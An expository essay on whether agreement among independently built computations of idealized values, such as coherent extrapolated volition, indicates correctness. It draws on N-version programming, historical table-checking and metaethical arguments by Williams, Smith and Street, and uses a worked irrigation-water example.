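# Agreement among independently built computations of idealized values as evidence of correctness

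## Computing idealized values without an answer key

Idealized values are what a person or group would value under specified better conditions, such as fuller information and longer reflection. Moral philosophers have long discussed the idea, often as an account of what is good for someone. Since the early 2000s, some artificial intelligence (AI) safety researchers have proposed using idealized values as the goal of a very capable AI system. The designers would write down an idealization procedure rather than a list of what is good. The procedure consists of the steps that lead from actual people and their present views to the values those people would reach. The system would then work out which values the steps lead to and act on them.

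A system that computes idealized values might get them wrong, and nobody has a list of right answers to check its output against. One suggested check is to build the system several times, with different architectures, training data or formal specifications, and see whether the outputs agree. When two bookkeepers reach the same total without conferring, the total is probably right. But two systems can also agree because they share a mistake, so how strongly their agreement supports the answer depends on how likely a shared mistake is.

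### Two proposals

The best-known proposal is coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), which Yudkowsky (2004) put forward in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* as a goal for an AI far more intelligent than people. He starts with a man called Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A, not knowing that the diamond is in box B. If Fred is given box A, he gets what he asked for but is disappointed. Yudkowsky calls box B Fred's "volition" because Fred would choose it if he knew where the diamond was.

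CEV extends this from one man and one fact to all living people and everything the AI knows about the world. It takes that knowledge and a model of each person's mind, as detailed as the job requires, and estimates what people would want if they "knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were", and had matured together. Yudkowsky tracks three quantities. Spread is how unpredictable a person's extrapolated wish is, muddle is how much it contradicts itself, and distance is how hard it would be to explain the wish to the person as he is now. Wishes cohere when they are strong, clear and predictable in many people and no strong opposition cancels them. The AI can act only on wishes that cohere. Yudkowsky also meant the first output to be provisional. The computation should work out what procedure, or what piece of code, humanity would want to run in its place.

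Yudkowsky did not expect exact results. An acceptable answer might be 99% confidence that a perfect extrapolation would find between 78% and 82% of people agreeing on some proposition. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later account that he and others edited, states the conditions more clearly: people know what the AI knows, can consider all the arguments, and understand and control themselves better. But it acknowledges that a phrase like "know more" is itself complicated and value-laden. A system might have to learn what the phrase means, because nobody can define it formally.

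The philosopher Nick Bostrom's name for the general approach is indirect normativity. Pablo, in *Indirect normativity*, an entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, glosses it as specifying an AI's values by reference to something else, such as what a rational agent would value under ideal conditions. One can put the idea as a utility function, a rule that assigns a number to every possible world. In Arbital's *Indirect decision theory* the rule is roughly

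U(w) = how good I would judge world w to be, after an idealized process of reflection.

The right-hand side is a description in English, which a computer cannot evaluate as it stands. Christiano (2012) tried to make it precise in *A formalization of indirect normativity*. His definition takes a mathematical description of one particular person, places her in a hypothetical setting with a powerful computer to help her, and uses whatever she would eventually answer. The output is a number, which the AI tries to make as large as possible. Someone could in principle write the definition out as code, but the code would take an absurdly long time to run. An AI would have to reason about what the code would return without running it, and it is unclear whether an AI could reason well about anything so abstract. Christiano did not think he had an adequate solution to the problem of controlling AI,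 but he claimed that, to his knowledge, no earlier goal had been both precise and not obviously terrible if an AI pursued it without restriction.

Christiano's definition has a right output, just as a very remote digit of pi has a right value, although no one can look it up. Before CEV can have a right output, someone must decide what its conditions mean. Yudkowsky aimed to pose the question so that approximating the answer becomes a matter "of simple fact". Whether anyone can do that depends on what "correct" means for a computation of this kind.

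Nobody has built either system, and no published work describes a system that fully computes idealized values in another way. Yudkowsky warned in 2004 that his essay described what he wanted and gave no method for getting it. The Arbital account recommends against making CEV the target for a project's first advanced AI because getting it right the first time seems improbable. So evidence on whether agreement between such systems would indicate correctness has to come from other kinds of computation.

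### Why nobody can check the output directly

An answer key, which software engineers call an oracle, is a trusted source of correct outputs for checking a system. For most programs, a key is easy to get, at least for a sample of cases. For example, a payroll programmer can calculate ten payslips by hand.

Idealized values have no answer key, mainly because the people whose values the system computes have not done the reflecting. Asking Fred whether "box B" is right only shows what he thinks while he still believes in box A. If his extrapolated wish is close to his present one, explanation solves the problem, since someone can open the box and show him. If it is far away, on Yudkowsky's account, he would find it incomprehensible, and his approval or disapproval would be worth little. Yudkowsky imagines Americans of 1800 looking at the America of 2000. Much of what they saw would horrify them,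 including changes that later generations count as moral progress. People's horror at an output, or their comfort with it, is therefore only weak evidence about whether it is right.

Waiting for people to do the reflecting themselves would not help much either. The actual future is one path, under conditions that no idealization procedure specifies, and the AI would influence that path. The Arbital account adds that people left alone for a thousand years might accidentally damage their own minds while trying to improve them, so even their eventual opinion would not be an answer key.

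Yudkowsky considered a limited inspection in which a person he calls the Last Judge, chosen for tolerance and broad-mindedness, would look at the predicted outcome and say only go or stop. This might well catch a catastrophe but probably not a subtle error, because the judge has done no more of the idealized reflection than anyone else. Inspection could also lead people to reject a good result. If the ancient Greeks had built a CEV and looked at the result, they might have thrown it out for containing too few glorious deaths in battle. But if they had refused on principle to look, an ordinary bug could have destroyed them. Repeatedly revising the procedure after inspection also selects for results that look acceptable, whether or not they are correct. Yudkowsky would allow the programmers about three tries. The worry behind such a limit, according to the later account, is that after a dozen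 attempts, the one that passed would probably be the first whose remaining flaws were all hidden.

Everyone already knows the answers to some questions. If a computation reported that humans have no coherent wish to avoid being killed by a runaway machine, the sensible conclusion would be that the computation was broken. A contributor to the LessWrong discussion *My plan for solving value loading is* suggests a similar test for utility functions, in which a very powerful mathematical system compares simple, formally described scenarios to see whether the function ranks them sensibly. The contributor calls the testing problem very hard and grants that such tests leave a lot of room for bad behaviour in complicated scenarios. A partial answer key like this is useful for rejecting bad systems, but it covers only the easy questions, and the system is built to answer the hard ones.

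### Checking by repetition

People have faced a milder form of this problem before. Until the twentieth century, astronomers, navigators and insurers depended on printed numerical tables calculated by human "computers". Anybody could in principle check an entry by recalculating it, but there were far too many entries for this to be practical, so the people in charge of tables had two computers do the same work and compared the results. According to Swade's *Automatic Computation*, the mathematician Charles Babbage's efforts to build a calculating machine started with one such comparison, which he made with the astronomer John Herschel in 1821.

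The science writer Dionysius Lardner (1834) described the practice in *The calculating engine*, a long article on Babbage's machine. (Some catalogues list the article under Babbage's name.) He wrote that the most certain check on errors of computation is to have separate and independent computers do the same work, and that the check is "still more decisive" if they use different methods. His advice combines separate construction, in which the people doing the work do not communicate, with what engineers now call forced diversity, which means requiring different methods rather than leaving the difference to chance.

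Lardner then said that the check fails more often than people suppose, and his examples show several ways it can fail. Surveyors in Ireland, comparing tables of logarithms, found six errors common to several sets that looked independent. The same six errors later turned up in thirteen sets of tables published in London between 1633 and 1822, in others from Paris, Berlin and Florence, and in two volumes printed in Chinese characters. The publishers had copied one another rather than computing the tables separately, and the errors went back to a book of 1628.

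In an 1822 letter to the chemist Humphry Davy, Babbage described a less obvious way to reach the same result. He wrote that misprints in a respected table are especially dangerous because independent computers "using the same tables will agree in the same errors". This can happen even if the computers have never met and each does the arithmetic perfectly. The copied logarithms and the misprinted tables are both cases of shared error, a mistake that two or more workers make for a common reason.

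In Lardner's strangest case, two computers working separately calculated the position of the star χ Cephei for the Astronomical Society's catalogue, and their wrong results matched in every figure. Neither copying nor a known fault in the sources explains the match. A careful examiner missed the error. The astronomer Francis Baily later suspected it, recalculated the position, and got the same wrong number; he noticed his mistake only when he went over the work again. Gaspard de Prony, who directed the great French tables of the 1790s, had many times seen three or more separate computers get the same wrong result. Presumably some calculations make one particular mistake likely. Baily could find his error by repeating the work because arithmetic has a right answer that a sufficiently careful person can reach.

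Software engineers took up the method in the late 1970s, when Liming Chen and Algirdas Avizienis at the University of California, Los Angeles, developed N-version programming. N teams each write a program, called a version, for the same task without consulting one another. The versions run side by side on the same inputs, and a component called the voter compares their outputs and passes on the majority's. By the 1980s, as Knight and Leveson report in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, engineers were using pairs of programs to control the wing flaps of the Airbus A310 and railway signals around Gothenburg. Both systems switched to a safe state when the programs disagreed, with the flap controller disconnecting and the signals turning red.

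Some engineers saw a second use for extra versions, in testing, and this is the use that matters for idealized values. Working out the right outputs for a large set of test cases is slow and expensive. Knight and Leveson explain that a tester with two versions can skip that work by running both on many inputs and counting an output as right whenever the two agree.

The argument for comparing independently built versions assumes that they fail independently, meaning that one version's failure doesn't change the probability that another fails. If each of three versions fails on one input in a thousand, and they fail independently, all three will fail together on one input in a billion. Two kinds of error can undermine this reasoning. A coincident failure occurs when two or more versions are wrong on the same input, whether or not their wrong outputs match. A matching wrong answer occurs when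 they are wrong in the same way, so comparing them doesn't reveal the error. Knight and Leveson tested the independence assumption with 27 separately written programs and found many more coincident failures than it would predict. They could count the failures because they had an additional, heavily tested program whose outputs they trusted, but nobody has such a program for idealized values.

### Three teams and eleven divisions

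Suppose a farming community has a fixed yearly supply of irrigation water and eleven proposals for dividing it. One gives every household an equal share, another divides the water by acreage, another by need, and the rest are mixtures and special cases. The members disagree, and they want to know which proposal they would choose together if they understood the facts better and had thought and talked about it for much longer. Three teams that do not communicate each build a computation to answer that question. All three computations return the seventh proposal.

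The versions can differ in three places, and how they differ determines how much more confident the community should be in the seventh proposal than it would have been with only one version.

Architecture is a system's design and method of calculation. One team might train a language model to predict what each member would say after long deliberation. Another might simulate the members as separate agents who argue, and a third might fit a statistical model to choices the members have made. Using different architectures guards against faults specific to one design, such as a simulation in which the agent that talks most tends to win. This is the closest equivalent to Lardner's different methods.

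Training data are the records from which a version learns about the people concerned and about the world. As with Babbage's misprinted tables, a flawed source shared by all the versions can lead them to the same error. If all three teams rely on the minutes of the community's meetings, where tenants seldom spoke, three quite different architectures may all produce a division that suits the landowners.

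The last element is the specification, the document or formalism that defines what the system should compute. In the water case, it would have to define who counts as a member, how much information and reflection to assume, and how to combine wishes that still conflict afterwards. Programmers writing multiple versions have usually worked from one set of requirements. One research group used three specifications in its experiment, each in a different language, but the same person wrote them all, and Knight and Leveson judged them to be independent only in syntax.

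Even people who have thought about a specification for years can miss a fault in it. Bostrom once suggested combining rival moral views by letting their delegates bargain, with a lottery to make one participant dictator if the bargaining failed. Thomas Cederborg pointed out that this gives bargaining power to people who simply want others to suffer. Suppose they are 1% of the population, and the outcome they want is a hundred times as bad for everyone else as the best outcome is good. Then the other 99% would concede almost anything to avoid the lottery. In a 2023 note in the Arbital account, Yudkowsky agreed that this justified abandoning the lottery as a starting point, and said he might not reliably have noticed the flaw himself. If three teams programmed that bargaining rule faithfully, their systems could all return the same bad division of the water, and differences in architecture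 or data would not reveal the error.

So there is a case for letting the teams write different specifications. In robustness analysis, scientists similarly change a model's assumptions to see whether a result still holds. But teams that assume different amounts of reflection, or count different people as members, are no longer attempting the same computation. If one of them had returned the fourth proposal instead of the seventh, it would not be obvious that anyone had made a mistake.

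## What a correct computation of idealized values would be

When all three teams return the seventh proposal, a member of the farming community might call the result right and mean any of three things. She might mean that each version returned the output its specification defines (faithful execution), that the specification captures what the members would value on reflection (adequate specification), or that the seventh proposal is the morally right way to divide the water (moral truth).

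Any of these can fail while another holds. A program can follow its specification exactly even though the author forgot the tenants. A specification can describe perfectly what the members would want, and what they would want, after years of well-informed thought, might be to cut off the village downstream. (Some philosophers think this last case is impossible, because they define moral truth by what people would value on reflection.)

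### Which agreement bears on which claim

Agreement among versions that share a specification can be evidence only that they carried it out faithfully. As with Bostrom's bargaining rule, faithful versions of a bad specification agree just as often as faithful versions of a good one. Suppose the members are 70% confident that their specification captures what they would choose. At best, agreement makes them certain that the specification leads to the seventh proposal. They should then be about 70% confident that they would choose that proposal on reflection, or about 73% if a bad specification has one chance in eleven of leading to the right proposal. If the seventh proposal looks absurd, they should trust the specification less, but a single version's output would have given them the same reason to do so. And if the specification is vague about who counts as a member, agreement may show only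 that the three teams interpreted it the same way.

To learn whether the specification is adequate, the community would need computations built to different specifications. One might call for ten years of private study, another for a long public assembly where everyone hears the same facts. If both lead to the seventh proposal, the result doesn't depend on assumptions found in only one of them, but it could still depend on one they share, such as leaving out the tenants.

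Moral truth is even harder to establish. Agreement among three systems about what these farmers would value establishes, at most, a fact about these farmers. Agreement would be more relevant to whether the division is moral if it extended to people who start from quite different values, such as nomadic herders or city-dwellers with no land. Even then, someone would have to explain why these people's agreement is a reason to think they are right.

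### From agreement to truth

The usual explanation is an argument with four premises:

1. Several inquirers, working separately and from different starting points, reach the same answer.
2. They could have reached many other answers, so their agreement is unlikely to be a coincidence.
3. If the answer is true, its truth would explain the agreement, because their methods respond to the truth.
4. Nothing else explains the agreement as well.

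So the answer is probably true.

Coincidence is easy to dismiss in the water case, since three teams choosing at random among eleven proposals would all pick the same one only once in 121 times. The fourth premise fails for the copied logarithm tables, which agree because they derive from a book of 1628. The third premise is hard to dispute for faithful execution, because a clear specification defines an output and competent programmers tend to produce it. It is also plausible for adequate specification, provided there is a fact about what the members would value and the teams have good evidence about the members. For moral truth, philosophers dispute this premise more than the others.

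In *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy* (1985), the British philosopher Bernard Williams distinguished science from ethics by what could explain agreement in each. Hilary Putnam quotes the central passage in his lecture *Bernard Williams and the Absolute Conception of the World*. In science, Williams wrote, inquirers should ideally converge on an answer, and the best explanation of their convergence should involve the idea that the answer represents how things are. He thought there was no coherent hope of this in ethics, at least at a high level of generality. He allowed that all of humanity might come to share one ethical outlook, but thought it would still be a mistake to believe that the way things are had guided them to it.

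This contrast rests on what Williams called the absolute conception of the world, a description that any investigators could reach, however different they were from us. It would leave out colours, because creatures with other eyes might have no use for the word "green", even though it is true that grass is green. It would also help to explain how investigators come to have it, and why their more local ways of seeing things differ. Williams could find no convincing theory of knowledge that did the same for ethics, "in even a distant analogy to the scientific case". He did not think mathematics offered a better model, because any consistent piece of mathematics can stand alongside the rest, whereas two consistent bodies of ethical thought can conflict. When they do, too many credible explanations of why people hold them have nothing to do with either being true.

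Williams's scepticism is about very general words like "right" and "good". He accepted that people who use a word like "cruel", which describes an action as well as condemning it, can know that it applies. If three versions agree that cutting off a widow's water in a drought would be cruel, they may agree because it would be. That depends on whether a machine could use the word well enough. Putnam reports an argument by Iris Murdoch and John McDowell that someone who studied "cruel" from the outside, without imaginatively sharing the concerns behind it, could predict how it applies in obvious cases, such as torture, but would be baffled by subtle ones. Several systems that learned the word that way might agree correctly about torture and then all make the same mistake about the widow.

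Williams also thought that reflection tends to weaken people's hold on such concepts. He wrote that there is some ethical knowledge, and that "in the less reflective past there has been more". Every idealization procedure adds reflection, and one that adds a great deal might leave people with fewer of the judgements whose truth could have explained their agreement.

Williams did leave room for one kind of ethical objectivity. Facts about human needs and motivations might show what social world would be best for human beings. If so, people would converge by coming to lead that life and have the desires that belong to it, and shared beliefs would largely follow. Williams doubted that the facts would single out one way of life, and expected them to leave many open. But agreement among well-built versions of the computation could be evidence that a certain life is best for human beings, because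 human nature would be part of what explained the agreement. This evidence would not directly establish the particular moral judgements that people living that life would make.

Putnam questioned whether the absolute conception is a reasonable standard. He pointed out that economics has laws even though nobody can define supply and demand in the language of physics. Williams answered that an ideal physics could explain such local descriptions, much as optics explains why a person looks tiny from the top of a hill. One can side with Putnam and still keep a more modest version of Williams's condition, which is that people's agreement on an answer is a poor reason to believe it if the answer's truth plays no part in explaining why they agree.

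### Whether rational people would agree

Michael Smith gave convergence a different role in *The Moral Problem* (1994). On his account, a person has a reason to do something in certain circumstances if a fully rational version of her would want her to do it in those circumstances. A fully rational person has no false beliefs, all the relevant true ones, and desires that fit together as well as possible. Smith also held that reasons are not relative to the person. When we talk about moral reasons, we therefore presuppose that all fully rational people would want the same things for any given situation, and if they would not, there are no moral facts. So for Smith, convergence is part of what makes a moral claim true, as well as evidence for it. If he is right, a specification that captured full rationality would also give moral truth.

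He had some evidence, since moral argument helped settle disputes over slavery and democracy that once looked as entrenched as any today. Differences of taste need not count against his view, because he treats a person's tastes as part of her circumstances. A farmer who loves melons can agree that somebody who prefers grain has reason to plant grain.

David Sobel, in *Do the Desires of Rational Agents Converge?* (1999), doubted that Smith had given good reason to expect convergence. It is hard to see where convergence would come from, since information and coherence have to work on the desires a person already has. One farmer may care most about the orchard his grandfather planted and another about equal shares, and each may have a coherent set of desires and be ignorant of nothing relevant. Smith could count these commitments as circumstances too, but then the farmers would agree only on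 what each should do given what each cares about, and they would still have to divide the water. The historical agreement about slavery is weak evidence of what every possible rational agent would want, because the people who reached it were all human beings who had argued within connected societies.

A designer can also produce convergence by accident. If all the specifications tell the system to drop any wish that conflicts with most other people's, the idealized members will agree with one another because of that instruction. Coherent extrapolated volition avoids relying on Smith's claim by acting only where wishes already cohere. If people's extrapolated wishes differ over pizza toppings, the AI should leave toppings alone on the Arbital account.

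The same account equates what is right, for a given speaker at a given time, with that speaker's own extrapolated volition. The answer depends on the speaker's actual mind, so coming to want murder would not make murder right. For one speaker, then, adequate specification and moral truth are equivalent. But on this account, it is also unlikely that all humans embody the same implicit moral questions. Ten systems could agree about Alice's extrapolated volition, and so about what is right in her sense of the word, but Bob's might still be different.

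### A rival explanation of shared values

Versions that model very different people might agree, for instance, that parents owe more to their own children than to strangers. Street (2006), in *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value*, explains such agreement without appealing to truth. Ancestors who cared for their offspring left more of them. Those who returned favours, or avoided people who had harmed them, also tended to do better. Natural selection shaped these simple motivations long before anybody could put a moral judgement into words, and the motivations then influenced people's moral judgements. Street says that her conclusions depend on a speculative evolutionary story being roughly correct.

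Street's target is realism about value, the view that some things are valuable independently of all our attitudes, including those we would hold on reflection. A realist must say how natural selection relates to these independent truths. If there is no relation, selection pushed human values in directions that had nothing to do with the truth, and it would be an extraordinary coincidence if most of them were correct. If there is a relation, the realist has to say that selection favoured ancestors who could grasp moral truths because grasping them was useful. Street calls this the tracking account and thinks it is bad science. It assumes an extra set of facts, it doesn't explain how perceiving them would have helped anyone survive, and it doesn't easily explain widespread tendencies that many people now reject, such as favouring one's own group over outsiders. It is simpler to say that selection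 favoured valuing one's children because people who valued their children looked after them.

One response is that people can reflect on their inherited impulses and correct errors, and idealization procedures depend on this. Street replies that people can assess some of their values only by appealing to other values. If evolution distorted all of them, reflection is like sorting through contaminated materials "with contaminated tools". More reflection would make people's values more consistent without bringing them closer to an independent truth. The problem resembles Babbage's misprinted tables because separate computations would share a source of error. Teams can vary the architecture, data and specification, but every version will still start from people with the same evolutionary history.

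Realists' answers differ in what they imply about agreement. In *Rescuing Tracking Theories of Morality*, Artiga (2015) defends the tracking relation against the three main objections to it. If the defence works, we share values partly because our ancestors got moral questions right, and agreement is some evidence of truth.

Other realists don't rely on tracking. They might start from a claim such as "survival is usually good". If it is true, evolution pushed people towards a truth when it made them value survival, even though nothing in the process was sensitive to that truth. This may save realism from Street's dilemma, but it doesn't help anyone who wants to use agreement as evidence, because people would have come to value survival, and their models would have agreed about it, whether or not survival was good. *Reason monolithism* (2023) finds that a realism of the kind T. M. Scanlon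 defends also doesn't need a tracking relation, so it escapes the dilemma as Street stated it but faces another version of it.

A third reply is that Street's argument proves too much. *Epistemic Companions-in-Guilt and Street's Darwinian Dilemma* (2011), a handout from a philosophy course, presents this as a common response. If evolution undermines realism about reasons for action, it also undermines realism about reasons for belief, and hardly anyone wants to say that what we have reason to believe depends on our attitudes. This is a serious worry, but Williams's condition still seems easier to meet for beliefs about predators than for beliefs about value. Street has to mention the predator to explain why noticing it was adaptive, but she can explain why valuing one's children was adaptive without mentioning that children are valuable.

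None of this undermines the claim of adequate specification. If the members would still favour their own children after any amount of reflection, then that is what they would value, and it doesn't matter that evolution is the reason. Street counts a view as antirealist, and exempts it from her argument, if it makes value depend on what a person would judge on reflection. She also counts as antirealist any view that uses people's actual attitudes to fix what "good" refers to, as the Arbital account seems to do with "right". On such views, two communities with different values use "good" in different senses, so they are not disagreeing about what is good.

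### If nothing lies beyond the procedure

Many people who like the idea of idealized values don't believe in moral truths of the kind Street attacks. They hold that something is valuable for a person because she would value it after a suitable idealization, a view philosophers call idealizing subjectivism. A realist could agree that a fully informed person would value the right things, but on the ground that she would then be able to see what was already valuable. Idealizing subjectivists think her idealized attitude makes the thing valuable for her, so its value doesn't exist independently of that attitude.

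That changes what agreement between procedures can show. When two thermometers agree, the air temperature explains why, and either reading could have been wrong. Suppose one procedure gives a farmer ten years alone with the facts, another gives her a year of debate with her neighbours, and she favours the seventh proposal after both. The obvious explanation is something stable in her, which is a fact about how she responds to the two procedures. There is no further fact about what is really valuable for her that both procedures detected, so their agreement can't be evidence of one.

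People seem to have a mixture of habits, loyalties, principles and second thoughts, many of which conflict, rather than a stored list of goals like one a simple program might have. If the farmer had such a list, it would contain her true values, and a good procedure would bring them out by adding information and leaving the list unchanged. But the procedure is needed because no such list exists, so nobody can pick the right procedure by checking which one preserves it.

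Other ways of picking a procedure also have problems. Giving the farmer all the facts doesn't tell her how to weigh her orchard against her neighbour's need, and the order in which she learns them may affect which values she ends up with. She could choose the procedure herself, but she may be as torn about procedures as she is about water, and she could choose badly. If she chooses as her idealized self would, somebody still has to pick a procedure for idealizing her. Her approving of a procedure afterwards isn't enough either, because effective indoctrination would also leave her approving of it.

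If all this is right, asking which of two reasonable procedures gives the true answer may be like asking which of two fair voting rules finds the true winner. Suppose a town can't decide between a single ballot and a runoff, and then discovers that the same candidate would win under either. The town can stop arguing about the rule, but it hasn't learned that she is the best candidate. In the same way, when several idealization procedures all lead to the seventh proposal, the community learns that its choice among them doesn't affect the decision about the water, so it can act without deciding which procedure has authority.

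This may be the most useful thing they could learn from agreement, especially if they were about to spend years arguing over procedures. Even on this view, agreement also settles what is true in one sense. "Tall" has no exact boundary, but a seven-foot man is tall wherever one reasonably draws it. Similarly, if every reasonable way of spelling out "what we would value on reflection" leads to the seventh proposal, then it is true that the members would value it on reflection. Agreement across all the reasonable procedures makes that claim true, rather than being evidence of a separate truth.

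The members still have to decide which procedures are reasonable, using the values they have now. They can't require agreement across every procedure, because someone could always invent one that leads to the fourth proposal. The philosopher Alex Horne concludes that a person's actual self is completely free to choose which ideal self has rational authority over it. If he is right, the members could reject the seventh proposal even if a dozen procedures all led to it. They might be ignoring good advice, but on this view they wouldn't be overlooking a moral fact.

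### Two awkward versions

Yudkowsky warned that calling a process an extrapolation of someone's volition doesn't make it one. His example is a process that decodes the waving leaves of a potted plant imagined in Fred's place. Suppose three teams write flawless programs to do this, and all report that Fred wants box A. The claim of faithful execution is true of all three programs, but the claim of adequate specification is false because nothing in Fred's mind affected the output. The agreement also fails Williams's condition, since the leaves explain it completely.

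An idealizing subjectivist has slightly more trouble explaining what went wrong, since the plant procedure has an output like any other. The natural answer is that neither Fred nor a slightly better-informed Fred would accept the procedure as a way of finding out what he values. This answer works well for plants, but less well when the specification counts only landowners as members of the farming community, because a landowner might readily accept that. The tenants would object, but their objection wouldn't count because the specification excludes them.

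The other awkward version gets the right answer by luck. Suppose the choice has narrowed to the second and seventh proposals, and the majority's idealized wish decides under the specification. On reflection, twenty tenants would favour the seventh and fifteen landowners the second, so a correct program returns the seventh, by 20 to 15. In the faulty version, the builders lost the records of ten tenants, which alone would have made the second proposal win by 15 to 10. But a programming error also counts each remaining tenant twice, so the program still returns the seventh by 20 to 15.

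The faulty version produces the output the specification defines, but without carrying out the specification. Anyone who compares it with a sound version will see matching answers and probably trust both versions a little more. They would be right to trust this answer, but the faulty version could still get the next question wrong. Suppose the next question is whether to dig a new canal to the north or the south. The ten tenants with missing records live in the south and would favour the southern route, as would the fifteen landowners, while the other ten tenants would prefer the north. The right answer is south, by 25 to 10, but the faulty version counts the ten northern tenants twice and reports north, by 20 to 15.

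## When two outputs agree, and what disagreement shows

In the last example, the faulty version and a sound one gave the same answer about the water but different answers about the canal. Anyone who had asked only about the water would have said that the two versions agree. How much versions agree therefore depends partly on the questions used to compare them. It also depends on the form of the answers, because some forms make agreement very easy.

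### What counts as agreement

The simplest output is a yes or a no, where there is only one wrong answer, so two versions that are both wrong always agree. *Reliability of Voting in Fault-Tolerant Software Systems for Small Output Spaces* (McAllister, Sun and Vouk, 1987) proposes a model of voting for programs with few possible outputs that treats correctness and agreement separately.

Two versions can also both answer yes and still disagree. Suppose the community asks only whether it should change how it divides the water. One version might answer yes because it concluded that the tenants should get more, and another because it concluded that the landowners should. In Knight and Leveson's experiment, each program had to decide whether to launch an interceptor at an incoming object and also report 240 intermediate results. The experimenters counted a failure if any of the 241 results differed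 from those of the program they trusted. If they had compared only the launch decisions, they would have missed every case in which a program got an intermediate result wrong but still reached the right decision.

When the output is a choice among eleven proposals, two versions agree if they choose the same one. Because there are ten ways to be wrong, wrong answers are less likely to match by luck than they would be with fewer proposals, so agreement should raise confidence more. But a single choice doesn't show how a version would judge the other ten proposals.

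One way to measure agreement between two rankings is to take every pair of proposals and check whether both rankings put the same one higher. Eleven proposals make 55 pairs. If two versions both put the seventh proposal first but rank the other ten in opposite orders, they agree on the ten pairs that include the seventh proposal and disagree on the other 45. They therefore agree on only 18% of pairs, whereas two random rankings would agree on about half. The disagreement doesn't matter if the community adopts the seventh proposal. But if that proposal turns out to need a pump nobody can afford, one version's next choice is the other's last.

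A utility function ranks proposals and also measures how much better one is than another. Its zero point and unit are arbitrary, as on a temperature scale, so two functions can assign quite different numbers and still agree completely. Two functions can also rank every proposal the same way but imply different choices when outcomes are uncertain. Suppose one version gives the seventh proposal 100, the fourth 90 and the present division 0, while another gives them 100, 20 and 0. The seventh proposal depends on an old dam, which has an even chance of failing and leaving the community with the present division, so trying it has an expected value of 50 in both versions. The fourth proposal is therefore the better choice under the first version, where it is worth 90, but not under the second, where it is worth only 20.

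Two utility functions that match on all eleven proposals may still differ on a twelfth. This matters if an AI will search for whatever scores highest, since it may find an option that scores very high on one function and disastrously low on the other. Yudkowsky also points out that human psychology doesn't run on utility functions, so choosing this form introduces some mismatch with what people would decide. Every version that has to output a utility function would share that mismatch.

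Texts are the hardest outputs to compare. If all three teams' systems return the sentence "Each household should have a fair share, with due regard to need", they agree word for word, but the sentence fits most of the eleven proposals. Two texts can also describe the same division in different words. It is better to ask each version what its text implies in particular cases, such as how many litres the widow gets in a dry July. If the numbers differ, the versions agree on very little, even if their paragraphs match.

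### Agreement among people and agreement among versions

CEV requires coherence, meaning agreement among people as predicted by a single computation. Yudkowsky doesn't measure this coherence by majority vote. A strong, clear preference held by 10% of humanity might cancel a slight, muddled preference held by 60%, and he thinks coherence should be easier to break than to create. Agreement among versions, by contrast, means that the outputs of several computations match, whatever those outputs say about people.

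Agreement between versions and coherence among the members can each exist without the other. One version might report that 95% of the members would choose the seventh proposal on reflection, and another that 95% would choose the fourth. Both results indicate a great deal of coherence, and at least one of them is wrong. Or all three versions might report that the members would remain evenly split however long they reflected, in which case the versions agree perfectly that there is no coherence.

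The 95% coherence is part of the computation's answer and doesn't indicate how likely that answer is to be right. All the simulated members come from the same program, so a bug that gave them all the same personality would produce almost perfect coherence. A second version without that bug would probably give a different answer, so it is useful to compare versions even when each shows near-unanimity.

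### Small differences near a threshold

If an AI may act only on wishes that cohere, someone has to set a threshold for how much coherence is enough. *The consistent comparison problem in N-version software* (Brilliant, Knight and Leveson, 1989) showed that such thresholds can make independently written versions of a program disagree even when none of them contains a mistake.

Two programs that do the same sums in a different order can reach slightly different totals, because computers keep only a limited number of digits. A machine that keeps three decimal places, for example, stores one third as 0.333, and three of those add up to 0.999 instead of 1. Whoever compares the outputs can usually ignore such tiny differences, but they matter when a program's next step depends on the total.

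Suppose the specification for the water case has two steps. Each version first calculates how strongly the members would support dividing the water by need, on a scale from 0 to 1. If the figure is 0.600 or less, the version returns the second proposal. Otherwise, it calculates their support for keeping a reserve for dry years. It returns the seventh proposal if this second figure is above 0.300 and the fourth if it isn't. The specification allows errors of up to 0.002 in either figure. The exact figures, which nobody knows, are 0.6004 and 0.3003.

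| Version | Support for dividing by need | Support for a reserve | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.601 | 0.301 | Seventh proposal |
| B | 0.601 | 0.299 | Fourth proposal |
| C | 0.599 | not calculated | Second proposal |

All the figures are as accurate as the specification requires, but the three versions return three different proposals, so there is no majority. With only one threshold, two of the three would have agreed, and either result would probably have been acceptable because support was so close to the threshold. The second threshold makes those two disagree as well.

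Rounding does not always make close figures agree. It turns both 0.599 and 0.601 into 0.60, but it turns 0.604 into 0.60 and 0.606 into 0.61, so two figures that used to be on the same side of the threshold are now on opposite sides. *Design Methods, Programming Techniques, and Issues*, a textbook chapter on fault-tolerant software, sets out a theorem by Brilliant and colleagues that no other rule will do better if each version has to apply it alone. This is because a rule that turned every pair of neighbouring figures into the same number would have to treat 0.599 like 0.600, 0.600 like 0.601, and so on along the whole scale, so it would turn every figure into the same number and be useless.

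The versions could instead exchange figures and settle on one before each comparison. That would remove the disagreement, but the versions would no longer be independent, and their agreement would partly be a result of the settling. Knight and Leveson used a milder remedy. They gave all their programmers the same function for comparing numbers to limited precision, because differences in the order of computation had made some programs appear to fail in an earlier experiment on the same problem. This avoided some false alarms, but a fault in that function could have affected all 27 programs.

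Brilliant and colleagues also suggested that each version flag any output that depends on a close comparison, so that the voter can ignore it. In the water case, the community would learn much more from "the seventh proposal, by a margin of 0.001" than from "the seventh proposal".

Flags help most when the disagreement soon passes. Two programs that switch an aircraft's flight mode at a certain height may briefly disagree as the aircraft crosses that height, but they will agree again once it has climbed further. Disagreement lasts longer if a program makes a permanent decision. One version may mark a sensor as failed and ignore it from then on, while the others keep using it. Their outputs may then differ indefinitely even though no version is faulty.

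A simulation of years of reflection could easily behave like the programs with the sensor. If a simulated farmer narrowly decides in the first month that her brother exaggerates, and stops listening to him, the next ten years of her thinking may go differently. The difference may also persist, since some models of reflection have several stable end points.

### Several right answers

Some questions have more than one right answer even with perfect arithmetic. If two programs are asked for a number whose square is 4, one may return 2 and the other −2. More generally, according to the textbook chapter, different methods of solving equations often find different solutions, and even a single method may do so if it starts from different points. Pullum, in *A new adjudicator for fault tolerant software applications*, calls the handling of multiple correct results a largely unexplored problem that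 limits the practical use of N-version programming.

Correct computations of idealized values could often disagree. If the specification requires a division of the water that the members would accept on reflection, and they would accept either the fourth proposal or the seventh, then two versions can return different proposals and both be right.

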